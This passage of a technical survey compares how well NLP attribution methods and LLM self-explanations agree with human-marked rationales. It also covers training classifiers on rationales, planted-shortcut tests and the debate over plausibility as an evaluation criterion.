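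The strict measure also makes comparison with earlier work misleading. Input×gradient scores 0.097 for BERT on the tweets, while its L2 version scored 0.774 in the study by Atanasova and colleagues. Both studies took tweets from the same source and called their measure MAP, but Mersha and colleagues collected new marks and calculated the scores differently. They also don't specify how they reduced input×gradient to one score per word.

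The BullySent results in *Training-Time Explainability* depend on the cut-off. When each method selects a fixed number of words, LIME has the highest IoU, 0.27. When each method selects all words above a threshold, LIME's IoU falls to 0.11, just below the 0.12 of both attention and Integrated Gradients. LIME still has the highest token-F1 with a threshold, 0.34. However, average token-F1 can be at most 0.20 when average IoU is 0.11, so the study must have averaged the two measures differently or made an error.

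These BullySent results also contradict the study's appendix, where attention has the highest IoU on both datasets and LIME the lowest. Attention's lead is therefore reliable only on HateXplain.

### Differences between tasks

*Learning to Explain* provides some of the clearest evidence that the task matters, because it uses the same measure and type of classifier on each dataset. Grad-CAM is the best existing method on HateXplain, with a token-F1 of 0.396, but on SST-2 it scores 0.234, below the random baseline of 0.258. LIME scores higher than Integrated Gradients on SST-2 (0.347 to 0.287) but lower on HateXplain (0.290 to 0.345). The task may not explain the whole reversal, because the number of selected words also differs, with three on SST-2 and nine on HateXplain.

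The ranking is most consistent across studies on HateXplain. Integrated Gradients beats LIME in all three studies in the table that use the dataset. Attention beats Integrated Gradients in both of the studies that include attention, though by only 0.017 in *Learning to Explain*. The results for sentiment are less consistent. Integrated Gradients beats LIME on SST-2 in the LIME-LLM paper, but that may be because LIME explained the wrong class.

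This weakens but does not overturn the claim that gradient methods agree best with people. None of the studies in the table reports using the L2 norm of the gradient, the version that did so well for Atanasova and colleagues. They use Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM or input×gradient, whose results depend on the choice of baseline or layer, or on how signs are handled.

### Differences between languages

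In *Training-Time Explainability*, attention agrees best with human rationales on HateXplain, which is in English, and LIME agrees best on BullySent, which mixes Hindi and English. This difference may not be due to language, because the datasets also have different posts and annotators, and the classifier is RoBERTa for HateXplain and XLM-R for BullySent.

That study also tested each attribution method on a separate classifier, trained to make that method's scores match the human marks. The weight on matching the marks was 5 for HateXplain and 0.05 for BullySent. Attention's lead on HateXplain may therefore show that attention is easy to train towards human marks, and its poor result on BullySent may reflect the lower weight. The study gives no agreement scores for a model trained only on labels, so it can't separate these effects from the effect of language.

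Jørgensen and colleagues used parallel texts, which allow a better comparison across languages. They translated 250 English sentences into Danish and Italian, corrected the translations by hand and had two native speakers annotate each language. Averaged over all models, SHAP has the higher ROC AUC and LIME has the higher rank-biased overlap in all three languages.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained each network on English, Danish, Italian or all three, and tested it in every language, which gives 24 combinations. SHAP has a higher ROC AUC than LIME in 22 of them. On rank-biased overlap, LIME scores higher in 10 of the 12 combinations in which the network was trained on the test language, but in only 4 of the 12 in which it wasn't. The ranking may therefore depend more on whether the network has learned the task in a language than on the language itself. Many of the gaps are small, and the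 24 results aren't independent because they use the same 250 sentences.

Word scores can vary a lot between translations even when the average agreement doesn't. In "A deep and meaningful film", "and" got the highest score, 2.70. In the Danish version, "og" got 0.67, far below the 2.32 for "meningsfuld" (meaningful). Annotators would probably mark the adjectives in both sentences. Jørgensen and colleagues didn't test gradient methods, so their study doesn't show whether those methods keep their rank across languages.

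### Differences between models

Mersha and colleagues tested the widest range of models, from TinyBERT (14.5 million parameters) to DeBERTa-xlarge. LIME leads in nine of their ten combinations of model and dataset. The exception is BERT on the tweets, where LRP and SHAP both beat LIME.

The other methods' scores depend heavily on the model. On film reviews, LRP ranks second for TinyBERT, at 0.643, but second to last for DeBERTa-xlarge, at 0.198. Grad-CAM's score rises from 0.144 to 0.650 between the same two models. Attention scores worse with each larger model on both datasets. Jakobsen and colleagues likewise found that agreement could rise or fall with model size, depending on the attribution method.

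The five models differ in design and training data as well as size. Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large better isolates the effect of size because they share a design. From BERT-base to BERT-large, LIME's score on film reviews rises from 0.698 to 0.890 and Grad-CAM's from 0.194 to 0.523, while LRP's falls from 0.274 to 0.208. These changes could still reflect differences between individual training runs, since the paper reports no variation between runs for this measure. The problems with the exact-rank score also apply here.

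### Language models that explain themselves

All these comparisons use classifiers from 2020 or earlier, even where the study is from 2026. People now often ask a general-purpose language model to classify a text, and they can ask the same model which words support its answer. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such self-explanations with human rationales and LRP.

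Brandl and Eberle gave the models a text and a question with two possible answers. If a model answered correctly, they asked it to return the relevant words. They then calculated LRP scores for the same answer and selected as many tokens as people had marked. The 2024 version of the study covers Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral, all small by current standards. Brandl and Eberle did not train any of the models on the tasks.

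On English film-review sentences, the self-explanations had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 with the human marks, except for Mixtral's, which had only 0.32 to 0.35. LRP's agreement with people was close to zero in most cases. Adjectives were the most common part of speech in the human marks and self-explanations, while nouns were the most common in LRP's selections.

Brandl and Eberle also used the parallel sentences of Jørgensen and colleagues. Llama 3.1's agreement with people was 0.54 to 0.59 in Danish and Italian, about as high as in English, although its developers don't officially support Danish. Llama 2 agreed with people clearly less in Danish and Italian than in English. Because the sentences have the same meaning in each language, this gap probably reflects how well Llama 2 handles the languages, though each language also had different annotators.

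The task made a bigger difference. In RaFoLa, a dataset of news articles annotated for signs of forced labour, people marked only 4% to 7% of the text for the four signs studied. The kappa between self-explanations and human annotations was 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, but only 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability. Llama 3.1 selected 23% of the text as evidence of abuse of vulnerability, while people marked 5%. Words such as "sexual" and "harassment" are easy to recognise, but evidence that an employer is exploiting someone's lack of options may be spread across an article.

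The comparison with LRP isn't quite fair. Without a limit, the models returned about 80% of the words in a film-review sentence, while people marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore gave the models a word limit based on the number people had marked, which Mistral still exceeded about a third of the time. They also based the length of LRP's selection on the human one, but LRP scored the whole prompt, and its highest-scoring tokens usually belonged to the instructions. If those tokens took up places in the selection, LRP could have had little overlap with the words people marked even if it ranked the words of the review sensibly.

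Brandl and Eberle point out that most models' self-explanations agreed with the human marks more than different groups of annotators had agreed with each other in Jakobsen and colleagues' data. But they told the models how many words to choose and compared those choices with a majority vote, which removes much of the variation between individuals. A fair test would ask a new annotator to choose the same number of words and compare those choices with the same majority vote.

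Self-explanations also differ from attribution methods in that the model is prompted to find words that support the label it has already chosen, which is almost exactly what a human annotator does. High agreement therefore shows that the model can do the annotator's task, but not that those words led to the label, because nothing in the procedure ties the explanation to the calculation that produced the label. When Brandl and Eberle masked the words selected by human annotators, self-explanations and LRP, the three sets had broadly similar effects on the probability of the correct answer.

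A later version of the study replaces Llama 2 and Mixtral with Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and adds input×gradient and a fact-checking dataset about climate change. Annotators agreed less on the new data, with an average kappa of 0.36 between pairs, so a model's score of 0.4 there isn't directly comparable to 0.4 on film reviews. The new version also analyzes influential tokens from the articles on abuse of vulnerability. Formatting made up 32% of the tokens from LRP for Mistral, but only about 2% of those in human annotations and in self-explanations. Annotators had no reason to mark formatting, but it may still have affected the model's answer.

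## Training models to match human rationales

Changing the classifier can also raise agreement, even when the attribution method stays the same. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues trained on human rationales to improve accuracy. Newer studies do so partly to make word scores match human marks more closely. *Learning to Explain* instead trains a separate network to produce the scores and leaves the classifier unchanged.

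### A loss with two terms

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the usual loss for training with rationales as

L = L_class + λ · L_expl.

The first term of the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The second measures the distance between the classifier's word scores and the human marks, and λ sets its weight. Training recomputes the word scores at every step, so the scoring method must take little compute, which favours attention and input×gradient over Shapley sampling.

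Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), the method Eilertsen and colleagues published in November 2025, takes its word scores from one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Its second term is the mean squared difference

L_expl = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is the attention on word i, rescaled to add up to 1, and rᵢ is its human mark, 0 or 1. The weight is 10. One training step on "The plot drags but the acting is a real delight" could go as follows:

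1. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.93, so the first term is −ln 0.93 = 0.07.
2. The chosen head puts 0.20 of its attention on "drags", 0.15 each on "but" and "delight", 0.10 each on "plot", "acting" and "real", and 0.05 on each of the other four words.
3. The mean squared difference from the marks on "acting", "real" and "delight" is 0.24.
4. The total loss is 0.07 + 10 × 0.24, or about 2.5.
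5. The software calculates how each weight in the network affects the total and shifts all of them slightly to lower it. The second term moves attention towards the three marked words and away from "drags" and "but", while the first raises the probability of "positive".

Attention weights sum to 1, so when a human has marked three words, those words can't each have a weight of 1. The second term of the loss is lowest when each marked word has a weight of one third. After training, the classifier can be used without human marks.

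The second term specifies where one head should put its attention. It does not include the predicted label, and it does not require the layers above that head to use the result.

### Results for SRA

Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain and a Portuguese version of BERT on HateBRXplain. They used human marks only for offensive and hateful posts. The table compares SRA on HateXplain with two models from Mathew and colleagues, one trained on labels alone and one whose last-layer attention was trained to match human marks. All word scores are attention weights. The last column shows how far the classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed.

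| Model | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token-F1 | AUPRC | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| BERT, last layer supervised | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 |
| SRA | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 |

SRA's IoU-F1 is four times that of BERT trained on labels alone, although the two papers may not calculate it in the same way. Its AUPRC is slightly lower, so SRA selects a set of words closer to the human rationale but doesn't rank the human-marked words higher overall. Mathew and colleagues' model trained on rationales agrees with people less on all three measures than their model trained without them, so training on rationales doesn't guarantee closer agreement.

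Removing the highlighted words affects SRA a little less than ordinary BERT. The difference is larger in Portuguese, where SRA's confidence falls by 0.454. For the same type of network without rationale training, confidence falls by 0.909 when LIME's words are removed and by 0.846 when SHAP's are. SRA seems to select somewhat fewer words, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this size.

Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the weight on the second term from 0 to 100. On HateXplain, IoU-F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while the classifier's F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 with no clear trend. They interpret this as better explanations with almost no loss in classification performance. I find this slightly suspicious, because if one head's attention can change this much while the network classifies equally well, its predictions may not depend much on that head.

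In one of their examples, which fits this reading, annotators labeled a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes as hate speech. SRA training moves the model's attention to the words people marked and raises the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%, but the model still predicts "offensive", so its output changed much less completely than its attention.

### The trade-off between accuracy and plausibility

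Resck and colleagues avoid training the word scores at all. Their second loss term gives the classifier the marked words alone, along with random selections of words from the same text, and requires the marked words to get the highest score for the correct label:

L_rat = −ln [exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))].

Here s₀ is the classifier's raw score for "positive" on "acting real delight", and s₁ and s₂ are its scores on two random selections, such as "plot is the". With scores of 2, 0.5 and 0, the loss is 0.31. Training can lower this loss only by changing how the classifier scores text, since the formula contains no attribution method.

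The two terms have weights that add up to 1. For each classifier and dataset pair, Resck and colleagues used an algorithm to find a range of weights and trained a model with each weighting. They then looked for models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model was at least as good on both accuracy and plausibility and better on one of them. They picked one of these models by hand for each pair and compared it with a model trained on labels alone. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then in LIME's AUPRC, both in percentage points. TF-IDF is a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

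| Dataset | DistilBERT | BERT-Mini | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | −0.80, +1.11 | −0.84, +2.46 | −9.35, +6.96 |
| Movie Reviews | −0.28, +0.50 | +0.28, +0.39 | +0.56, +0.85 |
| Tweets | +0.09, +1.32 | +0.37, +0.64 | +0.24, +0.40 |

The trade-off between accuracy and agreement is clear only on HateXplain. Both rose in five of the nine combinations. But Resck and colleagues chose the models using test results, so gains of half a point could come from that selection. They also trained only the final classification layer in these experiments, which limits how far the classifier could change.

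For DistilBERT on HateXplain, about half of the posts already had a perfect AUPRC, so they couldn't improve. Among the rest, the gain was 3.3 points instead of 1.1.

LIME's top words alone also became more sufficient for the prediction in most combinations, especially for BERT-Mini on HateXplain. However, the second term trains the classifier to be confident on fragments of text, which weakens this evidence.

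### Whether other attribution methods register the change

If training makes a classifier rely on the marked words, attribution methods not used in the training should also give those words high scores. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with a RoBERTa-based network trained on SST-2, using marks derived from the dataset's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. They trained either the top layer's attention or attention rollout, which combines all layers, to match the marks. In the rollout version shown here, they also forced the explanation loss close to its minimum.

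The table gives ROC AUC in percent, averaged over 15 training runs. ALTI and DecompX are further methods that trace each word's influence through the layers.

| | Labels only | Top-layer attention trained | Rollout trained, loss forced down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input×gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
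| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| Classifier F1, SST-2 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Classifier F1, Movie Reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |

Training the top layer's attention to match human rationales more than doubled its agreement with them but left most of the other scores unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues examined the layers separately and found that only the top layer, the only one the loss measured, had changed.

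Matching attention rollout to human rationales is harder to achieve through a local change in the model, and training for it changed the results of every method in the table. It also lowered the classifier's score on SST-2 by about three points. Training input×gradient to match instead lowered F1 on Movie Reviews from 91.0 to 75.8, with large differences between runs. Performance may have dropped because the words people marked don't contain everything a good sentiment classifier needs.

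The classifier trained on top-layer attention did better on Movie Reviews, which it had not seen in training. Greater reliance on the marked words probably does not explain this, since the models that seemed to rely on them more did worse there.

Less direct supervision may slightly change which words a model relies on. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* trains RoBERTa on a second task, predicting which words people marked, without training any attribution scores. AUPRC rose from 0.55 to 0.58 with Integrated Gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 with SHAP. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.6%, but elsewhere the paper gives 69.2% for RoBERTa without the second task, so the accuracy gain is hard to interpret.

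### Random marks and planted punctuation

Training on rationales sometimes improves accuracy. Kamp and colleagues (2025) trained the last-layer attention of four models to match human rationales on 14 versions of classification tasks. Average F1 improved on six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. The clearest gain was in BERT's detection of arguments about new topics, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo, the two models that process text only from left to right, didn't benefit on either version of the argument task.

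Such gains may not depend on which words people marked. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a control that earlier work lacked. They trained BERT and the newer DeBERTa to put attention either on the human-marked words or on the same number of randomly chosen words, unmarked where possible. Random words often improved F1 about as much, probably because any extra target makes it harder to memorise the training data. When they shuffled the labels, so that models could fit them only by memorising, models trained without an attention target began to memorise them, while models trained with either kind of target did not.

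They then planted a shortcut in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 training reviews by changing the sentence-ending punctuation to exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. At test time they reversed the pattern, so a classifier gets these reviews right if it follows the sentiment words and wrong if it follows the punctuation.

The table gives F1 for one loss function per model, squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa. With the other loss functions, the benefit of human-marked words over random words was generally smaller or less consistent.

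| Model and attention target | Reversed, 25% planted | Reversed, 50% | Reversed, 75% | Normal punctuation, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT, random words | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT, human marks | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, human marks | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

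Here the content of the marks matters. The last two columns for BERT are the most informative. With 75% of reviews altered, human marks raised F1 on normal reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, so BERT had learned more about the sentiment words. Yet it still followed the punctuation shortcut almost every time the two conflicted.

SHAP explanations didn't reflect the classifier's improvement, which only the altered reviews revealed. This complicates Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion, because unchanged attribution scores may mean that the method missed a change in the classifier.

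### The same question in images

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran a more systematic version of this experiment on images. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They also added a shortcut, which was either a coloured patch in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They used the garment's outline as the human rationale.

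Two of their training methods act on the explanation. One penalises attribution outside the garment, and the other matches the attribution map to the garment's outline. Another method trains the network to also classify the garment on a blank background, which is similar to what Resck and colleagues do with marked words.

The methods that act on the explanation raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. When the shortcut no longer matched the answer, they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the isolated garment improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's weight by its accuracy on this test, so the small accuracy gain from training explanations isn't due to weights chosen to favour plausibility.

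They also tested the networks on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. Training on the isolated garment raised this difference most reliably, at least for patches and backgrounds. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the garment and so can't be cut away.

The percentages from the image experiment don't transfer to text, but the experimental design does. So does the warning that a model can get better at its training target without getting better at the behaviour the target stands for. Planted punctuation corresponds to the coloured patch. A writing style or a topic's vocabulary is closer to the tint, because it affects both marked and unmarked words. Text has two further difficulties. Annotators leave out usable evidence, so their rationales are less exact than a garment's outline. Removing the unmarked words can also leave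 a fragment such as "acting real delight", which is no longer a sentence, while a garment on a blank background is still recognisable.

### Using the marked words or only displaying them

Suppose two classifiers both predict "positive" and put nearly all their attention on "acting", "real" and "delight". The first has learned to base its prediction on those words, while the second has learned only to put attention on them, and its prediction still depends on "but". Their agreement scores are identical, whichever version of the human marks they trained on. *Disagreeing Rationales* examines the choice of version.

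The test that separates them is to alter the marked and unmarked words in turn and observe the output:

| Sentence | Uses the marked words | Only displays them |
|---|---|---|
| The plot drags but the acting is a real delight | positive | positive |
| The plot drags but the acting is a real bore | negative | positive |
| The plot drags, yet the acting is a real delight | positive | may change |

Both alterations are necessary because a classifier that reacts to every word would pass the first and fail the second. Fluent replacements are safer than deletions, as with LIME's altered copies.

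The result also needs a baseline, since an ordinary sentiment classifier probably relies on "delight" already. Let M be the average fall in the original label's probability when the marked words change, and U the average fall when the unmarked words change but the correct label doesn't. Training on the marks has increased the network's use of the marked words if M − U is larger than it is for the same network trained on labels alone. A third network trained on random marks would show whether the increase depends on which words people chose.

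When a text repeats evidence, the test can still miss that the model uses it, as occlusion can. If the annotator marked only one copy of a word, the test has to change the other copies too.

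## Whether plausibility can rank explanation methods

Ranking explanation methods by their agreement with human rationales assumes that the classifier itself relies on the words people marked. Measuring agreement doesn't show that it does, but researchers often conclude that the method with higher agreement, on the same classifier and texts, explains the classifier better.

### A classifier that reacts to one token

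A hypothetical film site exports its reviews with a stray code, "zq", at the end of many positive ones. A classifier trained on this data learns to predict "positive" whenever the code is present, whatever the review says. Given "The plot drags but the acting is a real delight zq", it predicts "positive". It does the same if "bore" replaces "delight", and its confidence falls only when someone deletes "zq".

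An accurate attribution method ranks "zq" first and gives the other ten words scores near zero, so their order is arbitrary. The annotator marked "acting", "real" and "delight", none of which can rank higher than second. Over all orders of the ten words, the accurate method's average precision has a mean of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.64. A random order of all eleven words has a mean of 0.42. An inaccurate method that ranks "delight", "real" and "acting" highest gets a perfect 1.0, although changing those words does not change the output.

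Testing more reviews from this site would narrow the margin of error, but the conclusion would still be wrong. The untrained-model control would expose the inaccurate method only if that method's scores did not depend on the classifier at all.

Ranking methods by their agreement with annotators could mislead a developer. Bastings and colleagues applied four methods to one BERT classifier and one sentence about a film. The word "eastwood" got the highest score under the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest under both input×gradient and LIME. A developer might suspect that the classifier judges films by the names in them. An annotator would be unlikely to mark a name as a reason, so the ranking would penalize the gradient norm for its high score on "eastwood", whether or not the suspicion is correct.

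### Planting a known answer

Bastings and colleagues' tests with inserted tokens, described earlier, supply the missing premise, because a rule about those tokens sets the label. The texts with inserted tokens enlarge the training set by 20%. If the rule needs two tokens, some ordinary texts also get just one of them and keep their label, so that one token alone does not indicate the label. A method's score is the share of the k inserted tokens that it ranks among its top k words. The classifiers remained usable on ordinary texts, where their average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

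One objection is that the rule's label matches the text's real sentiment about half the time, so ordinary words may also support the prediction. *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023), which reuses the test, suggests this is one reason planted tokens lost some of the top ranks as training went on. Bastings and colleagues checked for this problem by using test texts in which the planted label always contradicted the original one, and got very similar results.

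The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT. The range covers nine tests, with three kinds of rule for each of three datasets.

| Method and setting | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 87% | 100% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 59% | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, raw class score | 47% | 99% |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, probability | 28% | 80% |
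| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline, raw class score | 14% | 79% |

In the three HateXplain comparisons described earlier, Integrated Gradients agreed with human rationales more than LIME did. It also came first among the seven methods that crowdworkers judged in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024). But on the toxic Wikipedia comments that Bastings and colleagues used, LIME with 3,000 copies found more of the planted tokens than any version of Integrated Gradients, under all three rules. These studies used different classifiers and settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives a reason to doubt that a ranking based on human judgement carries over to cases with a known answer.

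*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) tested a milder shortcut than a planted token that always decides the label. It replaced actors' names in about 0.3% of the training set of film reviews, so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained as a classifier, still learned to use the rest of the review. But its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor replaced the original one, and its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor.

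Eshuijs and colleagues then put either the "negative" actor or a neutral name into 1,000 positive reviews and tested whether the name's score distinguished the two. LIME and a new method, which traces the output of a few attention heads back to the input words, both did this better than Integrated Gradients. The test somewhat favors the new method, because its design came from studying how the network processes these same names. However, switching off those heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is separate evidence that they matter.

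Planted shortcuts can also vary in strength. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), planted terms in restaurant and business reviews had large SHAP scores, which shrank when the terms became less reliable clues to the rating. A useful method should show this pattern, but checking only the top-ranked word would not reveal it.

These tests also have limits. Bastings and colleagues used a single training run for each result, and the best method changed with the network and the rule. A method that finds a planted name may still misjudge ordinary sentiment words. Most planted tests also cover only evidence that is present in the text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares pairs of texts with a known difference in sentiment, using a language model's internal features instead of words. Attribution located inserted sentiment fairly well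 (ROC AUC 0.792) but was close to chance for deleted sentiment (0.520). In the same study, attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but poorly with the measured effects of altering the features, so agreement between methods cannot replace a known answer either.

A similar conflict can arise without planted tokens. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that hiding the words Integrated Gradients ranks highest greatly lowers accuracy on HateXplain, but that the method recovers few of the words people marked. The paper's explanation is that Integrated Gradients concentrates on a few toxic keywords and misses essential context. But if the classifier depends mainly on those keywords, Integrated Gradients has described it correctly, and only human readers need the context.

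### The case for using agreement

People have to understand an explanation before they can use it, and highlights that resemble their own reasons are easy to follow. Explanations can also reveal errors. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, give the example of a post that a classifier flags as misinformation. If the explanation makes no sense, the user has a hint that the flag is wrong. Some uses don't require an accurate account of the classifier. Bastings and colleagues point out that highlights that merely look sensible may help annotators work through documents faster.

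Agreement also takes little work to measure. Researchers have to repeat a user study for every new method, but they can score any number of methods against one set of human marks and get the same result each time. Schlegel and colleagues therefore want standard text-classification benchmarks to include rationales. They argue that marking adds little effort, because annotators have already worked out their reasons when they choose a label. This underestimates the effort, since participants in the experiment by Sullivan and colleagues took about 2.5 times as long when they marked rationales by dragging. But a dataset's creators have to do this extra work only once.

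Agreement can also be evidence about the methods if the classifier is known to use the same evidence people use. Suppose that altering "acting", "real" or "delight" changes the classifier's output and altering the other seven words does not. The words people marked then happen to be the ones that matter to the classifier, so a method that ranks "plot" first is wrong about it. A close match is also unlikely to be an accident if the score beats both chance and the untrained-model control.

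The results for BERT give this argument some support. For most gradient methods, the L2 norm agreed better with human rationales than the mean did, and tests with planted tokens later confirmed that choice. For LSTMs, choosing by agreement may have favoured the wrong version of input×gradient, and a researcher could not have detected the error from the agreement scores.

Schlegel and colleagues accept that overlap with human rationales doesn't show whether an explanation reflects the prediction process. It also doesn't show whether the explanation is useful. Someone may be convinced by an explanation of why a claim is misleading and still share the claim.

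### The call to abandon plausibility

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) urge researchers to stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. "XAI" stands for explainable AI. The 2025 version of their paper cites a review of studies that introduced new methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 studies with a quantitative evaluation, 62 used plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

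In their main example, doctors use a model that is right 90% of the time. Choosing the most plausible explanation method raises the share of predictions that the doctors accept by 5 percentage points, or 50 in every 1,000 cases. If a tenth of those 50 are wrong, like the model's predictions in general, the doctors wrongly accept 5 more predictions per 1,000 cases.

The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out how often the doctors would have been wrong on their own. If their own judgement were right 80% of the time, they would have made 10 errors in those 50 cases instead of 5. At 95%, they would have made only 2 or 3. Doctors can therefore accept more wrong predictions and still make fewer wrong decisions.

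Elsewhere in the paper, Jin and colleagues analyse the accuracy of the doctor and the model together. Let h be the doctor's accuracy and m the model's. Let a be the share of the model's correct predictions that the doctor accepts, and b the share of its wrong predictions that the doctor accepts. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's, their combined accuracy is

t = h + m(1 − h)a − (1 − m)hb.

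The term with a counts the doctor's errors that the model corrects, and the term with b counts the doctor's correct judgements that the model overrides. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, it can't help the doctor tell right predictions from wrong ones, so a equals b. Combined accuracy is then a weighted average of h and m and can't exceed the higher of the two. With h = 0.8, m = 0.9 and a = b = 0.95, combined accuracy is 0.895. If odd-looking explanations led the doctor to reject half of the wrong predictions while a stayed at 0.95, combined accuracy would rise to 0.931, higher than that of the doctor or the model alone.

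Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility is unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, because plausibility is defined only by comparing an explanation with a human one. This doesn't follow, since two quantities can be correlated even if neither is defined in terms of the other. It takes experiments to find out whether explanations look less plausible when a classifier is wrong, and the answer may vary between methods.

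For text, low overlap with human rationales on wrong predictions does not guarantee that users will notice the errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly calls the running example negative because of "drags", and the explanation highlights that word. The explanation shares no words with the human rationale for "positive", so measured agreement is low. But a user who sees only the prediction and the highlighted word may find the explanation entirely convincing.

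### What the medical data show

Jin and colleagues support their argument with two sets of medical data. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours in 25 scans, with help from a model and a heatmap of the image regions important to its prediction. They rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when a neurosurgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it didn't. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, Jin and colleagues estimate that a plausible heatmap raises the rate of agreement with the model from 77% to 94%.

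The estimate probably overstates the effect, since a doctor who already disagreed with the model had a reason to rate its heatmap low. The doctors recorded an initial judgement before seeing the model's prediction, so comparing cases with the same initial judgement would have been a better test.

The other data come from 16 explanation methods applied to five image classifiers, with 370 explanations per method. Plausibility here is the share of a heatmap's important features that fall inside the tumour's outline. Jin and colleagues call an explanation misleading if its plausibility exceeds the model's probability for the correct grade by more than 0.75. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to produce a larger number of misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

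This result follows almost directly from the definition. The classifiers' probabilities are the same for all 16 methods, so only plausibility can change the number of misleading explanations, and a method that raises plausibility on every scan can't reduce that number. The count also doesn't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. A network can base its grade on the tumour and still get the grade wrong, and a heatmap centred on the tumour is then both faithful and "misleading". Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the methods differed in faithfulness. They saw the same tendency among the five most faithful methods, but five are too few for a statistical test.

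The experiment shows that choosing the most plausible method carries a practical risk, because on these data that method also most often gives a convincing explanation for a wrong prediction.

### The uses Jin and colleagues still allow

Jin and colleagues would keep plausibility as a means, but not as an end. They would first require a method to pass a test of faithfulness. Researchers could then measure whether its explanations look plausible when predictions are right and implausible when they are wrong, and whether this helps users catch errors or biases. Jin and colleagues also accept training a model to use the evidence people use, as long as any gain in plausibility comes from what the model learns and not from how the method presents it. Ferreira and colleagues' experiments on rationale supervision show how hard it is to tell these two sources of improvement apart.

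Their objection extends to language models that justify their own answers. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that convincing reasons show only an ability to generate reasons. It cites psychological experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues in which attribution scores were more faithful than self-explanations and closer to human rationales. Brandl and Eberle found that self-explanations were closer to human rationales, so even the plausibility ranking of the two approaches isn't settled.

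### Testing whether classifiers use the marked words

Like the comparison of full texts with marked words by Kamp and colleagues, an earlier test of the missing premise needs no attribution method. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied two common faithfulness measures to the human marks themselves. Write p for the probability of the class that the classifier predicts from the full text. Then

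sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(unmarked words only)).

Both range from 0 to 1, and both would be high if the human marks captured everything a classifier relied on.

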